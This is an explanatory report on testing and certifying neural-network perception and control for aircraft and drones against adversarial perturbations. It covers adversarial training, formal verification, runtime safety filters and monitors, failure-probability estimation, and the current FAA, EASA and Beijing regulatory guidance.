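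## How are the failures used to repair the system or bound its errors?

When a test flight fails in a simulator, the tester can find out which part to repair by replacing one part at a time. For example, the tester can give the taxi controller the aircraft's true offset and heading instead of the network's estimates. If the aircraft then stays on the taxiway, the estimates caused the failure. If it still leaves the taxiway, either the controller is at fault or no controller could have kept the aircraft on the taxiway from that start position. In the ACAS Xu collisions that Bak and Tran found, the sensors were perfect, so the fault had to lie in the decision module.

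The tester then looks for the feature of the scene that causes the failures. Julian and colleagues, for example, traced the taxiing failures they found to the gap between two painted dashes. An engineer could respond by adding pictures of such gaps to the training data, making the controller average its estimates over several pictures, or excluding taxiways with long gaps from the operational design domain.

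The repaired system has to pass the flight it failed, but this alone proves little, because a network can memorize a single flight. The tester should therefore keep some of the failures out of the retraining, for example all those from one airport, and test the repaired system on them. The tester must also run a new search for failures, with at least as much computing time as the search that found the original one. Finally, the tester should repeat the ordinary flights to check that the repair hasn't broken something that used to work.

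### Training on the worst case

The researchers who tested TaxiNet with VerifAI retrained it on failures they had already collected. Adversarial training instead computes new failures throughout the training:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max J(θ, x + r, y) over all r with ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximum is the tester's search for the worst perturbation of an image x with correct answer y. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights θ to reduce the average loss E. In each round, the program takes a batch of images, perturbs them by running projected gradient descent (PGD) against the current network, and trains on the results. This changes the weights, so the next round needs new perturbations. With ten PGD steps, a round takes roughly eleven times as long as a round of ordinary training.

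Adversarial training often makes a network less accurate on unperturbed images. Suppose a runway detector can rely on either the shape of the runway's edges, which gives the right answer for 90% of images, or a faint surface texture, which gives it for 97%. Perturbations within the allowed size can reverse the texture but can't hide the edges. Ordinary training teaches the detector to use the texture, so it scores 97% on unperturbed images but fails under attack. Adversarial training teaches it to use the edges, so it scores 90% with or without an attack.

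Madry and colleagues (2017) measured such a trade-off in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, using small colour photographs in ten classes. With ordinary training, their larger network classified 95.2% of clean images correctly, but only 3.5% under a PGD attack that could change each pixel value by up to eight brightness levels. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images to 87.3% and raised accuracy under attack to 45.8%.

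Any loss of performance on clean images would affect every flight, while the worst-case noise might never occur, so a designer needs to know how the network performs on both. Li and colleagues give no clean-image result for their undefended runway network, so readers can't tell how much clean-image performance was lost through adversarial training.

### Attacks that know about the defence

Some defences only make failures harder to find. Suppose a designer rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before the image reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The network seems robust, but a change that pushes many pixels across a rounding boundary can still fool it. A tester who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing the gradient and put it back when checking the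 result.

Checks that reject suspicious inputs also need to be tested with perturbations designed to pass them. The alarm rate of one such check on person-following drones fell from 60.7% to 2.8% after Xie and colleagues optimised their patterns to pass it. If the tester has only an old set of perturbations, a good result may mean that the defence stops those perturbations and no others.

### A curriculum of attacks for drones

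Adversarial training at a single ε prepares a network for one strength of attack. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* describes a method that raises the strength in stages, for a simulated drone that must avoid moving obstacles. The drone's policy receives the relative positions of the destination and the obstacles, and the obstacles' velocities. It sets how strongly the destination attracts the drone, and how strongly and in which direction the obstacles deflect it.

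The researchers started with a policy that they had trained against an opponent with a 10% share in every action. They then perturbed the policy's inputs with ten-step PGD, raising the budget from ε = 2.0 to ε = 5.0 over 13 stages in steps of 0.25. If ε is in the simulator's units of distance, these perturbations are large, because the whole flight is only about 13 units long.

At each stage, the program retrains the critic, a network that predicts the total future reward Q. The critic's error over one step is

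TD = r + γ · Q(next state) − Q(current state)

where r is the reward just received and γ makes later rewards count for less. The program takes 128 of these errors, squared and scaled, from the current critic and 128 from the previous stage. It sorts both lists and averages the differences between entries of equal rank. For two short lists, (1, 2, 4) and (1, 3, 6), the average is (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1. Retraining keeps this number small, so that the critic does not lose what it learned from weaker attacks.

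The min-max formula requires the worst perturbation for the network in its current state, but the researchers computed the perturbations on a standard policy with no defence. A PGD attack on the adapted policy itself would be a harder test.

They compared the result with five other policies:

- a standard policy with no defence
- a policy trained with an opponent that sometimes takes over the action
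- a policy trained with an opponent that mixes its own choice into every action
- a policy trained to keep its actions steady under bounded input changes
- a policy trained on several attack strengths so that it adapts quickly to new ones

The first test added a constant error to the drone's GPS position. The adapted policy reached the destination within 500 steps in 99–100% of flights, compared with 20–24% for the best robust alternative. The standard policy did better than the robust alternatives but much worse than the adapted policy. Training against one kind of disturbance had evidently made the robust alternatives more vulnerable to another.

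Training did not use the GPS error, which the researchers describe as unseen. But they chose the policy from the stage at ε = 4.0 partly because it had the lowest median number of conflicts in a test with a constant GPS error and eight obstacles, so the comparison was not fully independent of the design. Reaching the destination in time also does not mean that the drone kept its distance on the way.

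### Perceived and true clearance

The second test shifted the drone's reported position away from the nearest obstacle, so that the obstacle seemed further off. The shift could reach 8 m but grow by only about 1.2 m per second, so it took almost seven seconds to build up. This budget combines the limit on size that Zongo and colleagues used with the limit on rate that Jung and colleagues measured. Most flights still reached the destination, so the researchers also measured

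D = minₜ(perceived clearance) − minₜ(true clearance)

If a drone's closest approach to an obstacle is 6 m according to its data but 3 m in reality, D is 3 m. The adapted policy had the smallest D at every traffic density. Its median step count was also up to 22% lower than that of the best robust alternative.

The researchers take a small D as a sign that the policy represents the danger more accurately. A simpler explanation is that the policy flew where the attack was weaker. The policy can't correct the false position, and the attack only starts near an obstacle, so a drone that keeps further away receives a smaller shift. D alone is also a poor measure of safety. A drone with a perceived clearance of 10 m and a true clearance of 5 m has a D of 5 m and is in no danger. A drone with a perceived clearance of 1.2 m and a true clearance of 1.0 m has a D of only 0.2 m, but is much closer to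 a collision. Researchers should report the smallest true clearance alongside D.

*Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, switches between policies during flight. It uses a standard policy and four policies trained against opponents whose share of each action ranged from 10% to 40%. The program keeps a running count of successes and failures for each policy. A success is more likely if an attack changes the policy's reward predictions only slightly. The program draws a random estimate of each policy's success rate from these counts and uses the policy with the highest estimate. It multiplies old counts by 0.8 at every update, so a policy that did well against a weak attack soon loses its lead when the attack becomes stronger.

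Under a 50-step PGD attack with four moving obstacles, switching gave about 5% more conflict-free flights than adversarial training and about 10% more than one of the other robust methods. Adversarially trained drones varied less in their number of conflicts but earned lower rewards, which Panda and Guo attribute to less efficient routes. This drop in reward parallels the loss of ordinary accuracy. Both studies used only simulations, and the later one lists repeated training from different random starts as future work, so some of the differences could come from chance variation between training runs.

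### Weighting errors by collision risk

A detector's ordinary loss may treat a missed aircraft at 3 km and one at 400 m as equally bad. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, add a term for the danger that each error creates:

L = L_detector + λ · ρ(s, e)

Here s is the true state of the encounter, e is the perception error, ρ is the resulting collision risk, and λ is the weight given to that risk. Suppose a missed detection at 3 km has a risk of 0.0001 and one at 400 m has a risk of 0.2. With λ = 10, the first adds 0.001 to the loss and the second adds 2. Training then mainly reduces missed detections at close range, even if this causes a few more far away.

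They also generated extra training data for the states where errors are most dangerous. In a simulated vision-based system that detects and avoids other aircraft, risk-driven design lowered collision risk by 37% compared with a baseline system.

Weighting errors by their risk addresses the mismatch that Chakraborty and colleagues found on the runway, where large errors were often harmless and smaller ones were not. But the weights depend on the controller. A new controller that turns earlier makes late misses less likely to matter, so the designer has to recompute the risk. Lowering the average risk also doesn't limit the harm the worst perturbation can cause.

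### A bound on every output

The worst error a search finds may be smaller than the true worst case. Verification instead computes an upper bound on the error that any perturbation within the budget can cause.

Take a network that estimates an aircraft's offset y in metres from only two pixels:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

y = h₁ − h₂

For x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, h₁ is 0.8, h₂ is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.3 m. With a budget of 0.1, x₁ can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 and x₂ from 0.3 to 0.5. The smallest possible h₁ is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the largest is 2 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1. In the same way, h₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The estimate therefore lies between 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 m and 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8 m.

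This interval contains every possible output, but it is too wide. Its lower end combines the smallest h₁, which occurs when the first pixel is dark, with the largest h₂, which occurs when that pixel is bright. Both hidden values are positive for every perturbation within the budget, so the formulas combine into y = x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5, which gives the exact range of 0 to 0.6 m. The network would meet a requirement that the estimate stay within 0.4 m of its original value, but the simple interval calculation cannot prove this.

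Better tools track how each value depends on the pixels. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) uses one such tool, CROWN, for a taxiing aircraft. CROWN encloses each output between two linear functions of the input, and in the two-pixel network it would find the exact range. Its bounds become loose when hidden units can be either zero or positive within the budget. If the sum inside such a unit can range from −0.1 to 0.3, the unit's output follows a bent line, which CROWN has to enclose with straight ones. The upper line rises from 0 at a sum of −0.1 to 0.3 at a sum of 0.3, so at a sum of zero it allows an output of 0.075, when the true output is 0. In a deep network with a large budget, this slack can add up until the bounds are useless.

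The largest shift that a perturbation can cause in an estimate lies between the largest shift found by search and the upper bound proved by verification. If PGD moves an estimate by 1.2 m and verification proves that no allowed perturbation can move it more than 2.0 m, the network passes a requirement of 2.5 m and fails one of 1 m. A requirement of 1.5 m stays undecided until the search finds a shift above 1.5 m or verification lowers the bound to 1.5 m or less.

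### Roll and contrast on the landing approach

Theau and Ducoffe wanted to explore the whole range of roll angles and contrast, which pixel budgets do not cover. Their August 2026 study uses GeoRobust, a search method that needs only the landing system's outputs.

For a roll limit of ±15°, the search starts at 0°, splits the range into thirds, and measures the position error at their centres of −10°, 0° and 10°. If the error is highest at 10°, it divides that third again and tries 6.7° and 13.3°. It also keeps returning to large pieces with lower errors, because a narrow peak could lie between the points it has tried.

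The corner detector was a YOLOv8-Pose network. Theau and Ducoffe do not state its size, but size matters less here than in formal verification. The search treats the whole landing chain as a black box, so a larger network only makes each trial slower.

On 100 images, GeoRobust found more failures than random trials or the gradient search at every roll limit from 2° to 30°. With up to 10° of roll and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times the original, the median error from the gradient search levelled off near 500 m, while GeoRobust's exceeded the 1,000 m safety limit within two seconds per image. A tester with only the gradient search would therefore have judged the system much safer than it is. With up to 30° of roll and contrast between 0.4 and 2.5 times the original, hardly any image stayed within the limit.

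The search also narrowed the range expected to contain the worst roll angle by more than 80% within ten rounds. Theau and Ducoffe propose checking the remaining range with a formal verifier, and describe the excluded part as safe. The search alone does not prove this, because it does not determine how fast the error can change with roll angle, and it converges on the worst case only with enough trials. Suppose the error is 300 m at the centre of an excluded piece 4° wide. If the error can change by at most 100 m per degree, it cannot exceed 500 m anywhere in the piece, and the piece is safe. If it can change by 400 m per degree, it could reach 1,100 m.

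Its theory also assumes that the error changes without jumps, which requires the same candidate runway to keep the highest confidence. A complete miss breaks this assumption. The results are therefore strong evidence of failures, but a failure could still exist where the search found none. This also applies to the 45° boundary, which the study calls a zone of guaranteed robustness. At most distances the gradient search reached that boundary without finding a failure, but GeoRobust found failures at about 30° or less.

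### GUARDIAN: overriding commands that might be unsafe

Verification before flight cannot cover every image the camera will take, so GUARDIAN runs its verification during flight, once for each image. It overrides the controller when a command could take the aircraft off the runway.

Rober and colleagues tested the filter on the taxi problem in X-Plane 11, again with images of 8 by 16 pixels and a speed of 5 m/s. They used the steering rule from the TaxiNet study by Chakraborty and colleagues, with the steering angle limited to 12° to either side. The controller acts ten times a second, and a run fails if the aircraft is more than 10 m from the centreline. Without the filter, disturbances computed by PGD with ε = 0.021 took the aircraft past this limit.

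The filter receives the disturbed image. If no pixel has changed by more than ε, the true image must lie within ε of the one received. CROWN computes the range of estimates for all such images, and the filter widens this range by the network's largest normal error. Suppose the network estimates an offset of 7.5 m from the centreline, the verified range is 6.8 to 8.4 m, and the normal error is at most 0.3 m. The true offset is then between 6.5 and 8.7 m. This range and the one for the heading form a box X that contains the true state.

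Next, the filter needs to know which states are still recoverable. A program computes this before the flight and stores it as a value V for each state x:

V(x) = min( c(x), max_u min_d V(f(x, u, d)) )

Here c(x) is the current distance to the runway edge, u the steering command, d a disturbance such as a small slip, and f the state one step later. V is the smallest future margin, as in the work of Chakraborty and colleagues, but it assumes the best possible steering under the worst possible disturbances instead of the network's steering. If V is negative, a bad enough run of disturbances will take the aircraft off the runway however it steers.

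For the controller's proposed command u, the filter then finds the worst case over the whole box:

Φ(X, u) = min V(f(s, u, d)) over all states s in X and all disturbances d

If Φ is zero or more, the filter passes the command through unchanged. Otherwise it replaces the command with the one that maximizes Φ. All of this took 0.032 ± 0.003 seconds per step on an ordinary desktop processor, about a third of the time available.

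With the filter, the aircraft stayed on the runway from the same start. For about 3 m, the box of possible states extended past the runway edge, so no command could have been safe for every state in it. The filter commanded a full right turn, which kept the aircraft on the runway because the true state was recoverable and a right turn was the best choice for every state near that edge, including the true one. Rober and colleagues also simulated 100,000 aircraft from different states inside the boxes, and none left the runway.

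### What the guarantee assumes

The proof requires that the aircraft starts in a recoverable state and that ε is at least as large as the real disturbance. A skid mark or a puddle can change a few pixels by much more than 0.021, and the box may then not contain the true state. The proof also requires a known limit on the network's normal error. Engineers can measure a limit on a set of calibration images, but the error on a new runway can exceed it. The TaxiNet network that followed a side stripe in the morning was wrong by metres without any attack, and a filter with an error allowance of 0.3 m would still have accepted its estimates.

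Two further assumptions are that, near the edge of the recoverable region, a single steering direction helps every state in the relevant part of the box, and that the box is small enough for this to hold. If the box stretched from 9 m left of the centreline to 9 m right of it, a turn that saved the aircraft in one position would make it unrecoverable in another. The filter has to check the size of the box during the flight, because the size depends on how sensitive the network is to each picture. The proof covers systems with one control input.

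In a second test, a simulated vehicle moving in two dimensions estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. Under attack, GUARDIAN kept every run safe, but a standard filter that treated the estimate as correct did not. GUARDIAN intervened more when the landmarks were arranged so that small errors in distance caused larger errors in position. A filter with a fixed safety margin would have to use the largest margin everywhere. One rival filter did so in a third, one-dimensional test, where it was equally cautious at both ends of the permitted range even though the estimate was reliable at one end.

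Size is the main obstacle to wider use. The program stores V on a grid, which needs a million points for 100 values of each of the three taxi variables. A flying aircraft described by six variables would need a trillion. Rober and colleagues suggest replacing the grid with a learned approximation, but the guarantee would then have to account for the approximation's errors too. CROWN's running time grows more slowly with the size of the network, but a runway detector has about a million inputs instead of 128. Cohen and colleagues' proofs for a small runway network already failed for most boxes at a fifth of a brightness step.

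The figure of 0.021 can't be compared directly with the 0.028 at which failures began in the 2020 taxi experiment. Both runs used pictures of the same size and the 10 m limit, but the networks and steering rules were different. The 2020 controller acted once a second and the GUARDIAN controller ten times, which gave the attack ten times as many chances to adjust. The 2020 figure also comes from a search over several budgets, while 0.021 is a budget at which one attack succeeded in the GUARDIAN test, and a smaller budget might have been enough.

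### Monitors for vision-based landing

A runtime monitor has a simpler task than a filter. It decides whether to trust the network's output on the current image and raises an alarm if not. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors into three types and apply the scheme to runway detection:

| Monitor | What it checks | Example of an alarm |
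|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | whether the conditions are those the system was designed for | the aircraft is too far from the approach line |
| Out of distribution | whether the image resembles the training data | a kind of terrain that the training images lack |
| Out of model scope | whether this network is likely to be wrong on this image | the runway's box suddenly changes size |

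The third type exists because an unfamiliar image is only a rough sign of an error. A network can work correctly on a new kind of terrain and still fail on an image that looks just like its training data. Dario and colleagues note that most methods for spotting unfamiliar images were built for classifiers and few exist for object detectors.

Computed perturbations are hard for all three to detect. A change of two brightness steps does not alter the weather, the position or the overall contrast, so a monitor of the design domain has nothing to detect. A monitor trained on natural images might detect the unusual noise, but a search can also look for noise that the monitor accepts. A check for sudden changes would catch a runway that vanishes for one image, but could miss an estimate that drifts by a metre per second.

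The four runway corners can also be checked against each other, because they give eight coordinates and the aircraft's position and attitude have only six unknowns. If no position and attitude fit all four corners well, at least one corner must be wrong. This check would usually catch a perturbation that moves the corners at random, but it would miss one that moves all four to where they would appear from a different position. The system would then report a wrong position with high confidence, which is the most dangerous error in a landing.

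In 2025, Zouzou and colleagues used conformal prediction, a statistical method that enlarges the detector's box by a margin measured on calibration images. With 100 such images and a target of 95%, the program finds the margin each image would have needed for the box to contain the runway, sorts these margins, and uses the 96th smallest. If that is 8 pixels, a box enlarged by 8 pixels contains the runway in at least 95% of new cases on average, provided the new images come from the same source as the calibration images. Familiar natural errors meet this condition, but a perturbation chosen because it causes the largest error does not, so the 95% figure no longer applies to it.

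It is still unclear how well any landing monitor would detect computed perturbations. A proper test would make the monitor part of the system under test:

maximise position error subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε and no alarm

The tester would also have to count false alarms on ordinary approaches. If a monitor wrongly rejects 1% of images, and these errors are independent, 63% of approaches with 100 images each will have at least one false alarm. Requiring three rejected images in a row before raising an alarm would almost eliminate false alarms, but a search could then find perturbations that cause a large error on two images, leave the third acceptable to the monitor, and repeat the pattern.

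## How much do the test results prove, and what do regulators ask for?

Researchers report four kinds of failure rate for learned flight systems, and the four can differ by orders of magnitude for the same aircraft.

| Rate | How the tester obtains it |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | inputs on which a search found a failure, divided by inputs attacked |
| Detector error rate | missed or false detections on ordinary images, divided by the objects or images tested |
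| Closed-loop failure rate | flights that end in a failure, divided by flights simulated |
| Probability of failure in operation | expected failures per flight hour or per landing in service |

Suppose a search with a budget of 2/255 hides the other aircraft in 80% of a drone's test images. On unaltered images, the detector misses it in 5%. In 10,000 simulated encounters with ordinary weather and traffic, the drone comes too close 20 times, or 0.2%. If the drone has one such encounter every 500 flight hours, the estimated probability of failure in operation is

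0.002 / 500 = 4 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour

This calculation does not use the 80%. To include it, the tester would have to know how often a pattern as harmful as the computed one occurs in flight. Random noise has practically no chance of producing such a pattern.

A second detector with an attack success rate of only 40% could still fail more often in service, for example because it misses aircraft that appear near a low sun. The attack success rate is useful for comparing how much margin two versions of a network have against the same attack, but it does not show which version is less likely to lead to an accident.

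### What a test report needs

An attack success rate means little without six other pieces of information:

| Information | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Perturbation budget | 80% at one brightness step looks the same as 80% at sixteen |
| Access | a weak black-box search can make a fragile network look robust |
| Search effort | nobody can tell whether "no failure found" followed ten attempts or a million |
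| Random baseline | the optimised pattern gets the credit for damage that any pattern would do |
| Undisturbed failure rate | failures that happen anyway count as successes of the attack |
| Repeated runs | one lucky or unlucky run passes for a typical one |

Counting aircraft that the detector misses even without an attack can considerably inflate the attack's success rate. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 100 aircraft without an attack and 50 under attack, including the original 20. Dividing 50 by 100 gives a success rate of 50%. But the attack caused only 30 of those misses, out of the 80 aircraft that the detector had found before, so its success rate is 37.5%.

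A usable result for one detector might read as follows. The tester had white-box access and ran 40 steps of projected gradient descent from each of five starting points, with ε = 2/255. The attack hid 312 of the 400 aircraft that the detector had found in the clean images, while the best of 200 random perturbations hid nine. In four repeats with other random seeds, the attack hid between 305 and 318. A report on a closed-loop test also needs to give the number of different start states and the number of flights from each.

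### What failure-free flights prove

If the true failure probability is p, the chance that n independent flights all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

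The last row applies to the worst failures. Certification rules for large passenger aircraft require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". Under official guidance, that means about one in a billion per flight hour. If each run simulated one flight hour, a thousand computers running at ten times real speed would need 34 years to complete three billion runs.

The 3,000 runs fall far short of this. If each run is one landing and the aircraft lands once every two flight hours, the bound of 0.1% per landing is 5 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, or 500,000 times the target. Even if an independent backup caught 999 of every 1,000 failures, the bound would still be 500 times the target.

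Manufacturers of conventional flight software also rely on more than testing to close this gap. They assign the software a development assurance level based on how serious its failure would be, and the level determines how strictly they have to write requirements, trace the code to them, review it and test it. Engineers can't trace a neural network's individual weights to requirements, so the argument that it is safe has to rely more on measured performance.

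The bound of 3/n also requires the runs to be independent and to come from the conditions the aircraft will meet in service. Suppose a tester flies 100 times in each of 30 scenes, and whether the aircraft fails depends almost entirely on the scene. The 3,000 flights then provide little more information than 30, and the bound is nearly 10% instead of 0.1%. One failure in 3,000 independent runs raises the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%. If the designers repair the fault and the same 3,000 runs then succeed, the 0.1% bound still does not apply, because the designers may have fitted the repair to those runs.

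Cases selected by a search are not a random sample of service conditions. If a program searches for hard landings and half of its 3,000 cases fail, that doesn't mean the aircraft will fail on half its landings. A search that finds no failure in 3,000 cases also doesn't establish a bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, though people more easily assume it does. Most of the cases may have come from one region of the possible conditions and very few from another. The result may still be better evidence of safety than 3,000 random flights, but the formula can't be used to calculate how much better.

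### Reweighting a biased sample

A tester can correct for a biased choice of cases if the bias is known. Importance sampling draws cases x from a distribution q that favours likely failures, and then gives each case a weight:

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ with wᵢ = p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here p is the distribution of cases in service, and fᵢ is 1 if case i fails and 0 if it doesn't. A case that the tester chose 50 times as often as it occurs in service has a weight of 1/50.

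Suppose 1% of landings face a low sun. The detector fails on half of these and on no others, so the true failure probability is 0.5%. In 1,000 ordinary test landings, the tester would expect only five failures. If half the test landings face a low sun instead, about 250 fail, a raw failure rate of 25%. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 250 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.5%, the correct value. The standard error is about 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.22 for the ordinary test. Ordinary testing would need about 66 times as many landings to reach the same accuracy.

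The method fails if q leaves out conditions that occur in service. For example, if the tester never includes fog, weighting the results cannot account for the failures that fog would cause.

Importance sampling can't convert an attack success rate into a failure rate for real flights, because a gradient search doesn't draw its perturbations from a known distribution, and the patterns it finds have almost no probability under any realistic one. The likelihood score in adaptive stress testing doesn't give a failure rate either, because it covers only one failing sequence at a time.

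### A failure probability for a runway detector

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues estimated how often a neural network would miss a runway. They varied the approach angle (1° to 7°) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles) in the X-Plane simulator. They assumed that in service, approach angles follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3° and a standard deviation of 0.5°, and that the network is needed more often close to the runway.

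Their program fits a Gaussian process to the images tested so far. This statistical model predicts the chance of a miss at every combination of angle and distance, and how uncertain that prediction is. In each round, the program uses the model to choose three new images:

- one where the model is most uncertain, to look for failures in unexplored conditions
- one near the predicted boundary between success and failure, to locate it more precisely
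- one from the region where the model predicts failures, with a preference for conditions that are common in service

The first two choices also favour common conditions at the start, but this preference fades as the search goes on.

After 333 rounds, the program had tested 999 images, and the detector had missed the runway in 571 of them, or 57.2%. To estimate the failure probability, Moss and colleagues then applied the fitted model to a grid of 500 by 500 combinations:

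P(failure) ≈ Σ p(xᵢ) g(xᵢ) / Σ p(xᵢ)

where g is 1 if the model predicts a miss and 0 otherwise. The result was 0.0058, or 0.58%, about a hundredth of the raw failure rate. The estimate settled after just over 400 images. If they had drawn all 999 images from the assumed service conditions, they would have expected about six misses, and chance alone would have made the estimate uncertain by around 40%.

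On three artificial problems with known answers, the method's error was below 1% after 999 tests. When Moss and colleagues fitted the same model to points chosen uniformly at random, the error was 5% to 26%. This is good evidence that the search works when two inputs determine the outcome and the failures form regions of moderate size. The true answer for the runway detector is unknown, and the model could miss a failure region small enough to fit between the tested points.

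Moss and colleagues stress that the estimate also depends heavily on p. Suppose a detector fails only when the approach angle is more than 1.5° away from 3°. If the angle has a standard deviation of 0.5°, this happens on about 0.3% of approaches. If the standard deviation is 0.75°, the same detector fails on about 4.5% of approaches, or about 17 times as often. Moss and colleagues recommend learning p from recorded flights. They also suggest checking the simulator by repeating some of the simulated cases in real flight, where it is safe.

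The 0.58% is a detector error rate, weighted by how common each condition is. It is not the probability of a crash or even a failed landing, because a single miss may do no harm. In 2023, the researchers were using the method alongside the usual software procedures to supplement the evidence for the FAA's certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

The calculation soon becomes harder as inputs are added. A grid with 500 values for each of six conditions would have more than 10¹⁶ points, so the tester would need to sample points rather than check them all. Images have too many pixels for this calculation, and Moss and colleagues deliberately varied flight conditions instead.

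A tester could still combine the two approaches by changing what counts as a failure. For each combination of angle and distance, the tester would search for a perturbation within ε that hides the runway, and the case would fail if the search found one. The weighted result would estimate the share of service conditions in which the detector has less than ε of margin. This would be more meaningful than an attack success rate on an arbitrary set of images, but it would still not be a probability of failure. Each case would also take far longer to test.

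### Beijing's draft test standard

One public authority, the Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation, has written minimum numbers for adversarial tests into a draft standard. *Technical specifications for security analysis of intelligent perception for unmanned platforms* (2025) covers the perception systems of drones, self-driving cars and robots. The city's police authority proposed the standard, and the drafting group included Tsinghua University, the Beijing Institute of Technology and the technology company Baidu.

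Under the draft, a tester has to prepare three sets of data:

| Data | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes | 10 scenes with 100 samples each |
| Difficult conditions, such as noise or heavy occlusion | 2 kinds of interference per type of sensor, 100 samples per class |
| Adversarial samples | 5 attack algorithms, 100 samples per class, or 10 if a real sensor records them |

The tester runs everything at least three times and calculates precision, recall and the following rates:

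miss rate = FN / (TP + FN)

false-detection rate = FP / (FP + TN)

attack success rate = samples that caused an error / all samples

TP is the number of real objects the system found, and FN is the number it missed. FP is the number of false detections, and TN (true negatives) is the number of non-objects the system correctly left unreported.

The last number is hard to define for object detectors, because an image has no natural number of non-objects. Suppose a detector processes 100 images that contain no aircraft and reports one false aircraft in each of 20 images. The false positive rate is 20% (20/100) if each image counts as one case, but 0.002% (20/1,000,000) if each of 10,000 candidate boxes per image counts as one.

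The draft recommends treating each object class as a separate target. One way to apply this is to check, for each image, whether the detector correctly reported that no aircraft was present. This makes true negatives (TN) countable, but five false aircraft in one image then count as one error, and a false aircraft next to a real one may not count at all. Counting false alarms per image or per flight hour would avoid this problem and be easier to relate to needless manoeuvres.

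The draft usefully separates the rates for misses and false detections, which many published attacks combine, but it sets no perturbation budget or pass mark. Its appendix lists 18 attack methods as examples, from the fast gradient sign method to adversarial patches and false sound sources. A manufacturer could choose five closely related kinds of pixel noise, set a tiny budget, and report a low attack success rate without testing a patch.

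The sample sizes are also small. Even if the samples were chosen at random, finding no successful attack in 100 of them would leave a 95% upper bound of 3% on the attack success rate. For ten samples recorded by a real sensor, the bound would be 26%. Repeating the test for three rounds adds little when the same stored images go into a network that always gives the same output for the same input. Repetition is more useful for tests with live sensors or attacks that start from random points.

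The consultation draft leaves its standard number, issue date and effective date blank. It is unclear whether Beijing has since adopted it, so manufacturers should not assume its minimums are in force.

### What binds a manufacturer today

As of late 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union appears to have a binding rule that requires adversarial tests for learned flight systems. The general certification rules still apply to these systems. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, points to its existing rules for aeroplanes and helicopters in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. These rules require every system to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard. A manufacturer whose runway detector fails in light haze would therefore have to deal with that failure, whether or not the rules mention neural networks.

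The roadmap is a plan rather than a rule, and the FAA intends to update it periodically. It acknowledges that the industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI. Its guiding principles include using existing aviation requirements where they are adequate, starting with lower-risk applications, and adopting industry standards. The principles set no failure rate or perturbation budget for learned systems.

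One of the FAA's principles is to separate "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. Test results for a fixed network apply to every aircraft that carries the same version. If a network changes in service, a perturbation that was harmless when tested may later cause a failure, so the tester would have to repeat the search or prove that the changes can't affect the results.

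The EU's AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, but its requirements for high-risk systems apply to certified aircraft indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that lawmakers must take these requirements into account when they write aviation rules for AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is now preparing such rules.

### EASA's guidance and its 2025 proposal

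The most detailed of these documents is EASA's 283-page concept paper on machine learning, the second issue of which appeared in March 2024. It covers AI that assists people (level 1) and AI that works with them (level 2). Its worked examples include a visual landing system and Boeing's automatic taxiing system, and researchers have attacked systems of both kinds in simulation. One of the paper's stated aims is to ensure robustness and the absence of unintended behaviour. EASA calls it a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, but may refer to it in individual certification projects. Applicants may therefore have to answer questions based on the paper even though it is not law.

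EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue in June and invited comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and level 3, in which the AI operates with little or no human intervention. These additions would cover a drone that uses a learned policy to avoid other aircraft without a pilot.

EASA began the rulemaking with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, based on the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, a second proposal was to follow in 2026, applying the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In *Navigating the Runway*, from the trade publication Halldale, EASA says the assurance requirements would depend on an AI system's authority and its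 effect on safety.

A paper that EASA (2026) presented to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific in September 2026 still describes the 2025 text as a proposal and does not list the second proposal among recent publications. The specifications show where European rules are heading, but they are not yet binding.

In the same paper, EASA treats robustness testing as part of the evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain. It says authorities should ask whether the tests cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, how the applicant verified the model's robustness, and how the results feed into the aircraft's safety assessment. The paper specifies no budget, attack algorithm or acceptable success rate. EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system.

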